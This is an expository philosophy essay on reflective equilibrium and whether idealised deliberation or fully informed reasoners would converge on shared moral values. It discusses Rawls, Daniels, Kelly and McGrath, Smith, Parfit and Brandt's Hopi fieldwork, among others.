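# Whether idealised deliberation converges on values that a wider public accepts

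## What reflective equilibrium is and what a claim of convergence says

Reflective equilibrium is a state in which a person's general principles and judgements about cases fit together after the person has revised each in the light of the other. Philosophers also use the name for the method of reaching that state, which is to start from what one already believes, look for principles that would account for it, and adjust both until they agree. In *Reflective Equilibrium*, the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Knight describes this as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy and says that more philosophers use it than openly endorse it.

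Many who use reflective equilibrium hold that a moral view is justified by surviving this kind of reflection. Some also expect that people who reflected well enough would come to agree. They usually mean agreement under idealised deliberation, which is reasoning with full information, consistency, enough time and no distorting pressure. Nobody has ever deliberated under those conditions, so the claim is partly a prediction about hypothetical people. Its content also depends a good deal on what "agree" means.

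### Mutual adjustment, from logic to ethics

The idea began in the philosophy of logic. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, a chapter of his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman (1955) asked what justifies induction, the step from cases we have observed to cases we have not. He approached the question through deduction. A deductive argument is valid if it conforms to the rules of deductive inference, even if its conclusion is false. Goodman thought the rules themselves are valid because they accord with the particular inferences people make and are prepared to stand by. Some philosophers had instead appealed to self-evident axioms, and others to the nature of the human mind.

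This looks circular, and Goodman admitted it, but he called the circle virtuous. We amend a rule if it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we give up an inference if it violates a rule we are unwilling to amend. On his account, the resulting agreement is all the justification that either needs. For example, a gambler who has watched a roulette wheel stop on red five times may infer that black is due, but this violates a rule the gambler relies on everywhere else, that past spins do not affect future ones, so the gambler gives up the inference. Practice constrains the rules but can also be corrected by them, much as a definition of "fish" has to fit most of what people call fish but may still exclude whales.

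Goodman also remarked in passing that different sets of rules may be equally valid, so from the beginning the method did not guarantee a single result.

John Rawls gave the method its name and made it central to ethics. In a footnote to *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition 1999, first published 1971), he credits Goodman with the parallel idea. To find principles of justice for a society's main institutions, Rawls imagined people choosing them in what he called the original position, where nobody knows their own wealth, social standing or idea of a good life. Because a different imaginary set-up could give different principles, he proposed working "from both ends". We describe the choice situation using weak, widely shared conditions, derive the principles that people in it would choose, and compare these with our firmest convictions, for example that religious intolerance and racial discrimination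 are unjust. Where they conflict, we change either the description or the conviction. Rawls assumed that going back and forth would eventually bring the principles and convictions into line, though he added that a new case or argument might upset the balance again.

### Considered judgements

The moral judgements that enter the process are considered judgements, which someone makes calmly, with relevant information and without an obvious source of bias. Rawls set aside judgements that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. The remaining judgements should come from someone with the ability, opportunity and desire to judge correctly.

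The exclusion of hesitant judgements is the contested part. Knight (2006), in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, imagines two rival principles, P and Q, that bear on the same ten cases. He is weakly inclined towards P's verdict in all ten, completely confident of Q's verdict in one, and not at all confident of it in the other nine. If he discards the weak judgements, Q wins, because the only judgement left supports it. If he keeps them, P does better in nine of the ten cases, and he must weigh nine mild inclinations against one strong conviction. Knight concludes that hesitant judgements should not be excluded. His example also matters for convergence, because it shows that a rule about which judgements to admit can decide the outcome before any reflection takes place.

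The filter also does little to restrict the content of moral judgements. A person may be calm, disinterested and well informed and still judge that something monstrous is permissible. Defenders of the method mostly accept this. According to Knight's encyclopedia entry, they reply that deciding in advance which moral beliefs are reasonable would stipulate the answer that reflection was meant to find.

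### Narrow and wide equilibrium

Rawls distinguished two forms of equilibrium, which he later called narrow and wide. In narrow equilibrium, a person finds principles that fit her existing judgements, correcting small irregularities along the way. Rawls compared this to a linguist's description of a native speaker's sense of grammar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier *Reflective Equilibrium*, by Norman Daniels, points to a limit of the comparison. We ask whether someone ought to hold her moral principles, particularly when a neighbour holds different ones, but nobody asks whether a speaker ought to have the grammar a linguist has described. Narrow equilibrium doesn't settle the question about moral principles. One person may reach a utilitarian equilibrium and another a Kantian or libertarian one.

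To reach wide equilibrium, a person also weighs rival principles and background theories. Ideally she considers every set of principles to which she might plausibly conform her judgements, together with all the relevant philosophical arguments. Rawls doubted that anyone could reach this ideal and settled for comparing his own theory with a few familiar rivals. In *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (2010, first published in 1979), Daniels argues against picturing a moral theory as just two layers, judgements and the principles that generate them. On that picture, justification looks hopeless unless one grants the judgements some special authority. Daniels adds a third layer of background theories, such as accounts of what a person is or of what morality does in a society. He says these theories must draw some of their support from judgements other than the ones the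 principles have to fit, because otherwise the person is counting the same convictions twice.

Reflection begins from the judgements, principles and background beliefs a person already holds, and readings of the method differ on how far she may move from them. The philosopher Michael DePaul distinguishes a conservative reading from a radical one, a distinction Knight's 2006 paper takes up. On the conservative reading, a person revises her commitments only to remove inconsistencies, and their initial strength determines which of them she revises. DePaul remarked that a machine could perhaps do this. The radical reading allows her to abandon even strong commitments when an argument or an experience persuades her. Rawls wrote that a person's sense of justice "may or may not undergo a radical shift", which leaves room for the radical reading. A forecast of agreement is far easier to believe on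 that reading, but it is also harder to test, because nothing in a person's starting point then fixes where she will end up.

### One conflict, two repairs

Suppose someone accepts the principle "save the greater number". She then considers a surgeon with five patients who will die without new organs and a sixth, in no danger, whose organs would save them all. She is confident that it would be wrong for the surgeon to kill the sixth patient to save the five. In this case, nobody will find out and the operations will succeed, so she cannot reconcile her judgement with the principle by saying that the killing would lead to more deaths in the long run. She has to revise or abandon the principle, or give up the judgement.

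She can change the principle, for example to "save the greater number, unless that requires killing someone who would otherwise live". This lets her keep her judgement about the surgeon, but she still has to test the new principle against other cases. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a track where it will kill one. If she thinks the bystander may turn it, her new principle is too strict and she will have to amend it again, perhaps by distinguishing deaths that are a means to the rescue from deaths that are a side effect of it.

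Or she can keep the principle and give up the judgement, which philosophers call biting the bullet. Rawls observed that people are especially likely to revise a judgement when they find an explanation for it that undermines their confidence in it. Peter Singer has proposed such an explanation for a similar case, in which someone pushes a large person off a footbridge to stop the trolley. He holds that our revulsion at this sort of killing is an emotional response that evolved in much older conditions, and that its origin gives it no moral weight. Someone convinced by this might say the same about our revulsion at the surgeon case and conclude that the surgeon should kill.

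Either way she reaches a coherent position. The philosopher D. W. Haslett, whom Knight's paper quotes, made the general point that coherence requires us to choose one of two contradictory principles but does not determine which. He thought this made the choice arbitrary. Knight answers that no method of moral justification can settle the choice without relying on somebody's judgement, so Haslett is asking for something nobody can supply. This seems a fair defence of reflective equilibrium as a way for one person to put her beliefs in order, but it gives no reason to expect two people to resolve a contradiction in the same way.

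If a person's views contain ten independent conflicts of this kind, each with two coherent repairs, there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, combinations of repairs. Further cases and background theories will eliminate many of them, and someone who predicts convergence is in effect predicting that they will eliminate nearly all. The conclusion may also depend on the order in which a person considers cases or resolves conflicts, which is called path dependence. Someone who settles the surgeon's case first may then apply a ban on killing to the trolley case, while someone who starts with the trolley may already be committed to counting lives when she reaches the surgeon.

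### What "converge" can mean

A claim of convergence may concern one person or several. Intrapersonal convergence means that one person reaches a single equilibrium from a given starting point, whatever choices she makes on the way. Interpersonal convergence means that different people reach the same or very similar conclusions through reflection. Rawls raised both issues, asking whether an equilibrium exists, whether it is unique, and whether the initial judgements or the course of reflection affect which equilibrium a person reaches. He put these questions aside as "far beyond our reach". For his own purposes, he assumed that people in equilibrium would hold roughly the same principles or would divide along a few traditional lines.

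Neither kind of convergence implies the other. Two people may each have only one equilibrium they can reach, and the two equilibria may be far apart. Or each may be able to reach several and happen to reach the same one. So a group's agreement after one discussion does not show that the same members would reach the same conclusion if the agenda were different.

Claims about several people also differ in strength. The strongest is that everyone reaches the same principle and the same verdicts. A weaker claim is that they reach compatible conclusions, which rest on different grounds but can guide a common practice. A Kantian may oppose the transplant because it uses the patient merely as a means, and a utilitarian because people would stop going to hospitals that allowed it. They can agree on the same hospital rules, even though they may disagree about a transplant that would stay secret for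 ever. Rawls's later idea of an overlapping consensus has this weaker form.

The weakest claim is that people agree more after reflection than they did at the start. If a hundred people split evenly over the surgeon and then, after a weekend of discussion, divide seventy to thirty, the chance that two of them picked at random disagree falls only from about 50 per cent to about 42. A result of this size would support the weakest claim but provide almost no evidence for the other two. Rawls asked for little more in *A Theory of Justice*, where he wrote that a theory which tends to reduce disagreement has done all one may reasonably ask.

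### What "accept" can mean

The discussion so far concerns only the people who do the reflecting. Rawls acknowledged this restriction, writing that for the purposes of his book only the views of the reader and the author counted. Public acceptance is agreement by people outside the deliberating group. It can mean their present opinion, the opinion they would hold if they had the relevant information and had thought the matter through, or their willingness to live under a shared rule even if they think it is mistaken.

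Daniels's encyclopedia entry gives an example of how present opinion can differ from opinion after reflection. Many people at first reject rationing medical treatment by age because they regard age, like race, as morally irrelevant. On reflection, they may notice that everyone ages but nobody changes race. A rule that treats people differently at different ages need not create inequality between persons if a health service applies it over whole lifetimes. Some might then come to think age rationing acceptable under certain conditions. Daniels offers this as a possible change of mind and reports no survey, so the example does not show that opinion changes this way.

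Willingness to live under the policy can differ from both. A woman of seventy might hear the argument, remain unconvinced, and still put up with the policy because it applies to everyone in turn and she had a fair say in its adoption. Her neighbour might find the argument sound but refuse to live under the policy because he does not trust the officials who would run it. An ordinary opinion poll would not record either attitude unless the pollster asked about willingness separately.

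Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first is whether people who agree after careful reflection do so because of their reasoning or because of the views they started with. The second is whether people outside the group would accept the result, either now, after reflecting themselves, or as a rule they could live with.

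## The argument that conclusions inherit their starting points

Since the 1970s, critics of reflective equilibrium have argued that people's conclusions depend heavily on the judgements they start with. Most wanted to explain why people can still disagree after reflection, but their argument also applies to agreement, since reflection may do little more than make the views people already shared more consistent.

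### Singer's and Brandt's objections

Peter Singer made an early version of the objection in *Sidgwick and Reflective Equilibrium* (1974). If a moral theory is valid whenever it fits someone's considered judgements in equilibrium, then incompatible theories may be valid for two people who live in different societies and start with different judgements. Singer thought Rawls had left no further sense in which either theory could be valid. He also distrusted the judgements themselves, tracing many of them to discarded religions, "warped views of sex and bodily functions" and customs that once helped a group to survive (quoted in Knight 2006).

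Defenders of the method reply that a person can take this suspicion into account as she reflects. According to Knight's encyclopedia entry, Folke Tersman has suggested two ways to do this. She can refuse to count a judgement as considered if it has a disreputable origin, or she can admit it and revise it later in light of what she learns about its history. Either way, she must first be convinced by the account of the judgement's origin, and two people may disagree about that too.

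Singer contrasted Rawls's method with that of the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who, on Singer's reading, looked for self-evident axioms. But Sidgwick knew that a claim can seem self-evident and still be false. One of his checks was whether other people accepted the axiom, so he too needed to know when agreement is evidence of truth.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt objected to the claim, made by defenders of reflective equilibrium, that a more coherent set of beliefs is better justified than a less coherent one. He argued that this is true only if some of the beliefs are credible to begin with, for example because they report observations. He thought that a firm moral conviction has no better standing than fiction, and he saw no reason to prefer one coherent set of fictions to another.

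Put together, the two objections give an argument like this:

1. A person seeking reflective equilibrium decides what to keep and what to revise by consulting her own judgements, including her judgement of which arguments are good.
2. People begin with different judgements, and many of the differences come from upbringing, religion or social position, which have no bearing on whether the judgements are true.
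3. Making judgements coherent does not reliably remove these influences, since a prejudice can be coherent with everything else a person believes.
4. So people who begin far enough apart may all reflect without error and still end up apart.
5. And if their starting points had no credibility, their conclusions have none either, whether or not they agree.

One can accept the prediction of disagreement and reject the claim about credibility. David Lewis, who regarded both intuitions and philosophical theories as opinions, thought it a reasonable goal for philosophers to bring their opinions into equilibrium. He also thought that two philosophers could do this as carefully as possible, make no mistake of method, and still disagree. In his example, one says that there is no god and the other says that there are countless gods, none of them in our world. At least one of them is wrong about the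 facts. This answers Singer's worry about relativism, because a view can be in equilibrium and false, but Brandt could still ask why either philosopher's opinions were worth making coherent.

Knight (2006) replies to Brandt that moral truth might depend in some way on what people believe once they have cleared away distortions, or that reflection might help us discover moral truths that do not depend on us. If either is possible, a belief that someone holds after reflection is slightly more likely to be true than an otherwise similar claim that nobody believes. Knight thinks this slight advantage can be decisive because no observation can show what is right or wrong.

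If my believing a principle is weak evidence for it, then my neighbour's believing the opposite, after her own reflection, is weak evidence against it, and the two may cancel out. Knight says in a note that he is not considering cases with more than one reasoner, but he concedes that someone else could follow the same procedure and reach the contrary conclusion. He imagines two coherent packages of principles, judgements and background theories, with no outside consideration to favour either. If I end up with the first package, the only explanation is that I believe it.

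### When a method is to blame

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath gave the argument a more exact form in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). They begin by noting that even methods nobody wants to abandon can lead someone who follows them perfectly to a false belief, so this possibility alone is not a good objection to a method. A jury may weigh all the evidence properly and convict an innocent woman because the real culprit hid the weapon in her house. The jurors were reasonable but unlucky. A method is in more serious trouble if someone can follow it perfectly and end up with a view that it is unreasonable to hold. We cannot put that down to bad luck, because we follow methods in order to form our beliefs reasonably.

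Kelly and McGrath are willing to grant that one person would converge on a single equilibrium, but they deny that different people would converge on the same one. A person's equilibrium would be unique only relative to the considered judgements she started with, and other people start with different ones.

Different starting points matter less in the sciences. If two biologists disagree about how long fruit flies live, they can breed some and count the days, and after enough flies their first opinions will hardly matter. They may not throw out a count because it conflicts with a favourite hypothesis, whereas someone seeking reflective equilibrium may give up even a confident moral judgement because it conflicts with a principle she likes better. McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, lists the contrast with science among the main reasons for doubting that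 moral inquiry can succeed at all. He adds that ideology and emotion may help explain why moral disagreement lasts.

Kelly and McGrath's example of an unreasonable starting point is the judgement that we are morally required to kill people at random. This judgement could pass Rawls's tests for a considered judgement. Someone who held it would encounter many conflicting principles, but she would reject them all if she were more confident in the judgement than in any of them. She would then have followed the method correctly and still be unreasonable.

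Knight's entry defends the method by comparing it to science. A scientist with an unshakable commitment to creationism might appear to follow scientific procedure and reach unreasonable findings, and we would not blame science for it. I doubt the comparison holds.

A creationist must at some point set aside evidence that good scientific practice requires her to weigh, while someone who believes in random killing may have considered every argument and found none convincing. Knight also mentions a more resigned reply, that perverse conclusions may not be unreasonable for someone whose other beliefs are so unlike ours.

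Kelly and McGrath propose that people should begin from judgements they are justified in holding. Most defenders of the method refuse to set any such condition in advance. McPherson discusses a similar amendment, which requires people to start from reasonable judgements and revise them in reasonable ways. It would exclude judgements in favour of random killing, but he finds it "close to vacuous" as guidance, since almost everyone who believes in moral inquiry already accepts it and the dispute is about what is reasonable. Such a condition also gives little reason to expect agreement, because two people who cannot agree about abortion may not agree about which judgements on abortion are justified enough to start from.

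### How much a person inherits

DePaul's radical reading allows that Marx or Nietzsche could win a person over, in which case her initial judgements would have little influence on her conclusions. Knight goes further in his 2006 paper and requires people to seek out experiences that might correct a one-sided upbringing. In his example, a white middle-class man watches a film about the daily lives of black working-class women. Knight also requires people to find out what others believe, at home and abroad, and to try to explain the differences. He expects that someone who holds a judgement only because of an outmoded religious view will probably notice this and drop it. He admits that very little can be done about a prejudice that survives the fullest reflection.

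McPherson answers that people also differ in what persuades them. He imagines Joe, who notices a conflict among his judgements about capital punishment and responds by forming a new belief about the moral value of art. Joe thinks this is sensible, and his revision meets Rawls's standard because Rawls asked only that people revise with conviction and confidence. McPherson's more realistic case is the gambler's fallacy, which some people endorse and might still endorse after hearing a sound argument against it. As a teenager, he lost money to a friend over the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle in which switching doors doubles the chance of winning, even though the friend had clearly explained the correct reasoning before they bet.

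These examples stretch the idea of a starting point. If it includes every disposition to find one argument better than another, then mathematicians' conclusions depend on their starting points too, and the objection is no longer specific to ethics. The relevant, narrower claim is that a person's initial moral judgements largely settle her final ones, whatever arguments she meets. Whether this is true depends partly on how far people with different judgements respond to the same arguments. Two people who disagree about eating meat may come to agree if evidence about animal pain moves them both. Philosophers cannot settle the question from premises alone, and some have begun to study it with computer simulations.

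There is also some reason to expect reflection to unsettle people's views. Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, reports that most positions, his own included, fail when he tests them on their own terms. Yet philosophers who use reflective equilibrium often end up close to where they began, and Stephen Stich accused its users in epistemology of "cultural chauvinism". Millgram thinks their views change little because philosophers who are already conservative tend to find the method congenial. If he is right, their record is better evidence of who uses the method than of what reflection can do.

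### Background theories and the alternatives

Daniels argued in 1979 that wide equilibrium makes moral disagreements more tractable, because people can often trace them to disagreements about background theories. Suppose two people disagree about long prison sentences. If one thinks long sentences deter crime and the other doesn't, research on deterrence may bring them closer. This is an advantage over comparing moral convictions alone. But the research won't help if they agree about deterrence and disagree about whether criminals deserve to suffer.

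People may also accept a background theory only because it supports a moral judgement they already hold. Knight's entry describes someone who is convinced that nobody should be very badly off. She also believes that nobody should be badly off except through their own choices, and that nobody is responsible for their choices. Together these beliefs support her conviction. But if she accepted the claim about responsibility only because she already held that conviction, she has gained no new support for it. Someone without the conviction would have no reason to accept her argument, and the two would argue about free will without getting any closer to agreement on justice. Daniels's requirement that background theories have independent support rules out this kind of reasoning, but it does not ensure that people will share the judgements that provide the support.

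T. M. Scanlon defends the method more generally by claiming that its apparent alternatives are illusory. If Singer or Brandt has a good argument against trusting some of our judgements, a person seeking wide equilibrium has to consider it along with the rest. McPherson accepts that the method takes in such arguments, but he counts this as a weakness, because philosophers who disagree about whether to trust intuitions about cases will bring the same disagreement into their reflection. He also thinks there are real alternatives, namely views on which a consideration matters whatever the person reflecting thinks of it. And even if we could not reason in any other way, our results might still lack credibility, just as we might be unable to resist induction and yet be unjustified in using it.

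When two people reach different equilibria, Scanlon advises each to look for where their reasoning diverged and ask who made the better decision there. He does not assume that conscientious reflection is enough to justify a conclusion, so his advice, though sensible, gives up the simplest account of justification. Each person must also use her own judgment to assess the disputed decision, and she may well decide that she was right.

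Scanlon says that if two people with conflicting views find no fault on either side, the proper conclusion is pluralism, which allows that both views may be equally justified. Catherine Elgin and Michael DePaul also accept that there may be more than one acceptable result. Elgin gives a person's initial commitments some presumption in their favour, since a system of beliefs may be coherent only because it ignores whatever counts against it. McPherson reads DePaul as thinking that any real alternative to the method would require people to submit to an "alien authority".

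McPherson tests this with a woman he calls Hapless, who believes that suffering does not matter if it will happen on a future Tuesday. She could make her views more coherent by her own standards, or she could switch to a more reasonable set of views for no reason that makes sense to her. Only the first change would look rational to her. McPherson is willing to grant that this counts for something, but he regards ethics as a public project, in which other inquirers need not defer to her any more than scientists defer to a consistent crank. Pluralists can reply that most disputes are not between ordinary people and someone like Hapless. Their position is still a problem for anyone who values agreement, because if a view can be justified without agreement among reflective people, a lack of agreement is no longer an objection to it.

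### Starting alike and ending apart

So far the disagreements have been between people who begin in different places. Path dependence may also separate people who begin in the same place. Consider three claims that many people find plausible on first hearing:

- We must save a child drowning in front of us if it costs us only a small sum.
- When two cases are otherwise alike, distance makes no difference to what we owe.
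- We may spend the same small sum on a luxury when it could have saved a child far away.

If the cases differ only in distance, any two of these three claims are consistent, but all three are not. Singer's argument for famine relief keeps the claims about rescue and distance and rejects the one about luxury. Suppose someone considers the claims one at a time and accepts each unless it conflicts with what she has already accepted. She will always reject the last one. The six possible orders therefore lead to three different positions. Three people with the same initial inclinations, following the same rule, could end up with three different views about what they owe to strangers.

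A sensible person would reason less mechanically, perhaps by reviewing all three claims and dropping the one she is least confident in. The result would then be the same whatever order she considered them in, as long as the order had not affected her confidence. But psychologists have found that order sometimes affects people's verdicts on moral cases, even when those people are professional philosophers. McPherson cites Daniel Bonevac's *Reflection Without Equilibrium* (2004) on a similar difficulty in formal models of belief revision, where procedures that avoid path dependence typically have other objectionable features.

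McPherson concludes that there is probably no single set of principles a person would accept in wide equilibrium, because what she would accept depends on the route she takes. Ten arguments can be considered in 3,628,800 different orders, and he thinks it very plausible that the different routes would not lead even to a cluster of similar theories. If he is right, Kelly and McGrath conceded too much in granting that each person's own deliberation would converge, and any theory that appeals to what a fully informed person would conclude faces the same problem.

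The evidence does not fully support this conclusion, though. An effect that appears when people judge two cases in one sitting may fade by the time they have considered hundreds. Knight points out in his entry that someone who knows about order effects can also compensate for them, for example by considering the cases again in reverse. How much this would help is an empirical question. In his 2006 paper, he is less worried about people whose judgements drift over time. He says that reflection can justify a belief without guaranteeing its truth, and that it is reasonable to hold the belief as long as no alternative is more plausible.

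### Agreement among like-minded people

If inherited starting points explain why groups disagree, they can also explain why the members of one group agree. Suppose everyone in a seminar has had a similar education and begins with similar judgements about rights, welfare and fairness. Reflection removes a few inconsistencies, and they end up with similar principles. They would probably have agreed whether or not their reasoning was any good, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they reasoned well.

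Grammar, which Millgram calls the method's home turf, is an example. Native speakers largely agree about which sentences sound right because they learned the same language. Their agreement is good evidence about that language because they need shared conventions to communicate in it. Nobody would take the agreement of English speakers as evidence about German. If moral judgements were like this, agreement within a group would be evidence about the morality its members had learned.

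Some invented figures illustrate the point about evidence. Suppose we think a group's members are equally likely to be responding to the merits of the arguments or merely carrying their starting points forward. If they all began with similar views, the chance that they will agree may be 90 per cent either way, so their agreement leaves the odds even. If they began far apart, the chance of agreement might be 90 per cent when they respond to the merits and only 10 per cent when they don't. Agreement would then raise the probability that they are responding to the merits from 50 to 90 per cent. But a slanted agenda or deference to a confident speaker might also produce agreement in a mixed group. If that raises the chance of agreement without responding to the merits from 10 to 60 per cent, the probability that they are responding to the merits rises only to 60 per cent.

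A shared conclusion can be true even if it is inherited from shared starting points. Most people begin by judging that it is wrong to torture someone for fun, and their agreement after reflection is probably inherited, but this does not make the judgement less credible. However, like-minded people cannot count their agreement as much additional support beyond what their starting points already had. If they all come to accept something that none of them believed at first, their initial judgements explain the agreement less easily, although shared training in what counts as a good argument still might explain it.

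Choosing who may take part can also produce agreement. Rawls excluded judgements from which a person stands to gain. McPherson, following Kelly and McGrath, objects that this would discount what oppressed people think about oppression. If a group excluded members on the same grounds, it might agree more easily just because it had removed the people most likely to dissent.

It would help with this problem if people treated reflective equilibrium as Millgram proposes, as a signal to start trying out views that are alien and critical of their own, rather than as the usual sign that they have finished. He draws on a suggestion by Menachem Fisch and Yitzhak Benbaji that criticism from someone we trust can dislodge a settled position when criticism from within cannot. For a like-minded group, that critic would have to come from outside the group.

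Outsiders' approval is not a simple test either, because it may depend on whether they share the group's starting points rather than on how good the group's reasoning was. For some purposes this hardly matters. On Millgram's reading, Rawls wanted political institutions that would not collapse, which meant that citizens had to find them reasonable enough to cooperate with. Principles fitted to the citizens' own judgements are likely to seem reasonable to them, so here it helps that conclusions inherit their starting points. But it helps only with citizens whose judgements resemble the ones the principles were fitted to.

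## Arguments that fully informed reasoners would agree

If people's conclusions depend heavily on their starting views, people who start far apart will agree only if something brings their views closer. Several philosophers have thought that information and good reasoning would do this, and they expect most moral disagreement to disappear once people stop being ignorant, biased or confused. Some of them have built this prediction into their accounts of what morality is, so those accounts would be seriously weakened if it were false.

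### What the theories idealise

Roderick Firth set out one of the best-known versions in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952). He proposed that when we call an act wrong, we mean that any ideal observer would react to it with something like disapproval. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine all of them vividly, including what the act is like for everyone it affects. The observer is also consistent, has no personal stake or special attachments, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth left out moral knowledge because including it would make the definition of "wrong" circular.

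Firth's definition refers to how "any" ideal observer would react, so it requires the observers to be unanimous. If a thousand of them consider a lie told to spare someone's feelings and all but one disapprove, then by his definition it is false that the lie was wrong. It is hard to see what would guarantee unanimity. Two judges with no stake in a case and a perfect grasp of the facts can still differ over how far mercy should reduce a deserved punishment, and both may be normal human beings.

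In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith idealised a person's own desires. *Converging on values* (Hubin 1999) describes the problem of the title as how to reconcile the objectivity of moral statements with their power to motivate us, given that motivation depends on desires, which vary from person to person. Smith's solution separates motivating reasons, which come from the desires a person has, from normative reasons, which come from the desires she would have about her actual situation if she were fully rational. Someone who wants to drink from a glass of petrol because she thinks it is gin has a motivating reason to drink it but no normative reason.

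For Smith, a fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes making one's desires more coherent and unified, which is close to seeking reflective equilibrium among them. On this account, an act is right only if all fully rational people would want it done in the circumstances.

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit predicted that people would have similar normative beliefs if they all knew the relevant non-normative facts, used the same normative concepts, understood and carefully reflected on the arguments, and were free of distorting influences. He thought some things matter whatever anyone believes or wants, so he did not define moral truth by this agreement. But he also thought we recognise such truths by something like intuition, and admitted that this view would be hard to defend if people in ideal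 conditions still disagreed deeply.

Disagreement among fully rational people would therefore be a bigger problem for Smith than for Parfit. If such people would want different things, Smith has to conclude that there are no normative reasons of the kind morality requires, and so that nothing is right or wrong. Parfit could still say that there are moral truths, though he would have much less reason to think that anyone can find them.

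Parfit offered some evidence for convergence by arguing that the best versions of Kantian ethics, contractualism and rule consequentialism support the same principles. He compared their defenders to people climbing one mountain from different sides. If he is right, they reach compatible conclusions from different grounds. However, Parfit revised each theory before comparing them, and some Kantians replied that they did not recognise his version of Kantian ethics.

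### Whether rational people would want the same things

Smith wrote in a later retrospective that his general question in *The Moral Problem* was what we think the world is like and whether it is that way. He addresses both parts in his case for convergence, claiming that our talk about normative reasons can be true only if the desires of fully rational people would converge, and that we have grounds for some confidence that they would. In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) argues that Smith does not adequately justify either claim.

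Smith's case for the first claim begins with how people ordinarily argue. When two people argue about whether there is a reason to keep a promise, they seem to be disagreeing about the same thing. If each were only reporting what she would want after reflection, they would not be disagreeing. But people also talk about reasons in ways that do not require convergence. If a woman loves opera and her brother finds it boring, she can have a reason to go tonight and he can have a reason to stay at home, without any contradiction.

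Smith can answer that tastes are part of a person's circumstances, so all fully rational people might want opera lovers to go to the opera and people bored by it to stay at home. This answer handles the opera case, but Smith needs to limit what counts as a circumstance. If a person's deepest values also count, all rational people could agree that cruel people should be cruel, and convergence would be guaranteed without settling any moral dispute. If those values don't count, Smith needs a way to tell a value from a taste that does not already assume which desires rational people would share.

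Smith supports the claim that desires would in fact converge by pointing to the history of moral argument. People who argue about morals often come to agree, and entrenched disputes over slavery and the position of women have given way to wide agreement. He suggests that when a dispute persists, one side is often relying on something other than free reflection, such as religious authority.

This is evidence that arguments change people's minds, but it is weaker than Smith needs. Wars, laws and changes in who held power also helped end those disputes, and people raised after a victory tend to share the victors' opinion. The evidence also concerns settled disputes, so we can't infer from it what would happen in disputes over abortion or the moral status of animals, where both sides have heard the main arguments for decades.

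### A coherent and well-informed Caligula

In 1999 Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty. This character's only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. He makes no errors of fact or logic and knows exactly what his victims feel, and more information would only make him better at causing suffering.

Sharon Street took up the example in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), where Caligula is one of several ideally coherent eccentrics. She holds that a person's reasons depend on her own values and that being rational doesn't require any particular values. On her view, a perfectly coherent Caligula would have no reason of his own to stop, though the rest of us would have excellent reasons to stop him. She thinks this is less troubling than it sounds, because a being whose only aim was to cause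 suffering would be more like a visitor from another planet than like the cruel people we have met. Those people have many other human concerns, and most of them would be making a mistake by their own standards.

The eccentric in Street's title comes from Parfit and is the model for McPherson's Hapless. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday, but his preferences are harder to make coherent than they seem. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, takes up her point that if his preferences change at midnight, he will regret the operation he has scheduled, and his earlier and later selves will in effect work against each other. Caligula's preferences are easier to make coherent because his aim stays the same all week.

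Smith might answer that Caligula has failed to make his desires systematic. If Caligula minds his own pain but enjoys everyone else's, he has to explain what makes him special. This argument works against an ordinary sadist, but not against a Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible, including his own.

Smith's later work suggests another reply. He argued that every ideal agent must want to help people exercise their rational capacities and must want not to interfere with them, partly because each agent relies on her future self not to interfere with her. If he is right, Caligula is not fully rational. Critics suspect that Smith has put a moral conclusion into the definition of an agent, much as Kelly and McGrath's demand for justified starting points shifts the dispute to which starting points are justified.

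Caligula is an easier case for Parfit. He predicts how people would think, and nobody has found a calm, informed and coherent person who values only cruelty. He also never claimed that coherence was enough, so he can say that Caligula reasons perfectly well from his aims but fails to respond to a reason that the badness of pain gives everyone, though he cannot prove this from anything Caligula accepts.

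Parfit predicts that fully informed reasoners would agree if nothing distorted their judgement. If we call a man's judgement distorted simply because he approves of cruelty, no case could count against this prediction. There must be separate evidence of distortion, such as a lie he believes or a profit he stands to make.

### Brandt among the Hopi

To learn how often real disagreements survive when the facts are agreed, philosophers have looked beyond imaginary emperors to a case reported by Richard Brandt, the critic of coherence from the previous section. Brandt did fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona in the 1940s and published it as *Hopi Ethics* (1954). He learned that Hopi children caught birds, tied strings to them and played with them as toys, so roughly that the birds often suffered broken limbs and died. Hopi adults apparently saw nothing wrong with this, whereas Brandt expected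 most white Americans to object.

Brandt looked for a factual disagreement that would explain the difference in judgement, such as a Hopi belief that birds felt no pain or that animals who suffered would be rewarded after death. He found none. If anything, the Hopi seemed to regard animals as closer to human beings than white Americans did. He concluded that the two groups had a basic difference of attitude towards causing pain to animals.

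In "How to Argue about Disagreement" (2008), John Doris and Alexandra Plakias use the case to challenge philosophers who expect disagreement to vanish under ideal conditions. Those philosophers need what Doris and Plakias call a defusing explanation for each lasting dispute, for example that someone is ignorant of a fact, partial or irrational. Brandt had looked for the most obvious explanation of this kind and not found one. Doris and Plakias also draw on studies of honour in the American South, where Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen found more sympathy for violent responses to insults than in the North.

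Michele Moody-Adams had already argued, in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), that Brandt could not have established a basic moral disagreement between the Hopi and the Americans, because he had to show that they were judging the same act, understood in the same way. Two people can agree that a bird feels pain and still understand a child's play with it differently, because they have different beliefs about what birds are for, how children should learn, or how people and animals are related. A visitor can hardly check all of these beliefs. She also objected to treating a few informants as if they spoke for a whole culture, since members of a culture argue with one another and put up with things they have never considered or do not really approve of.

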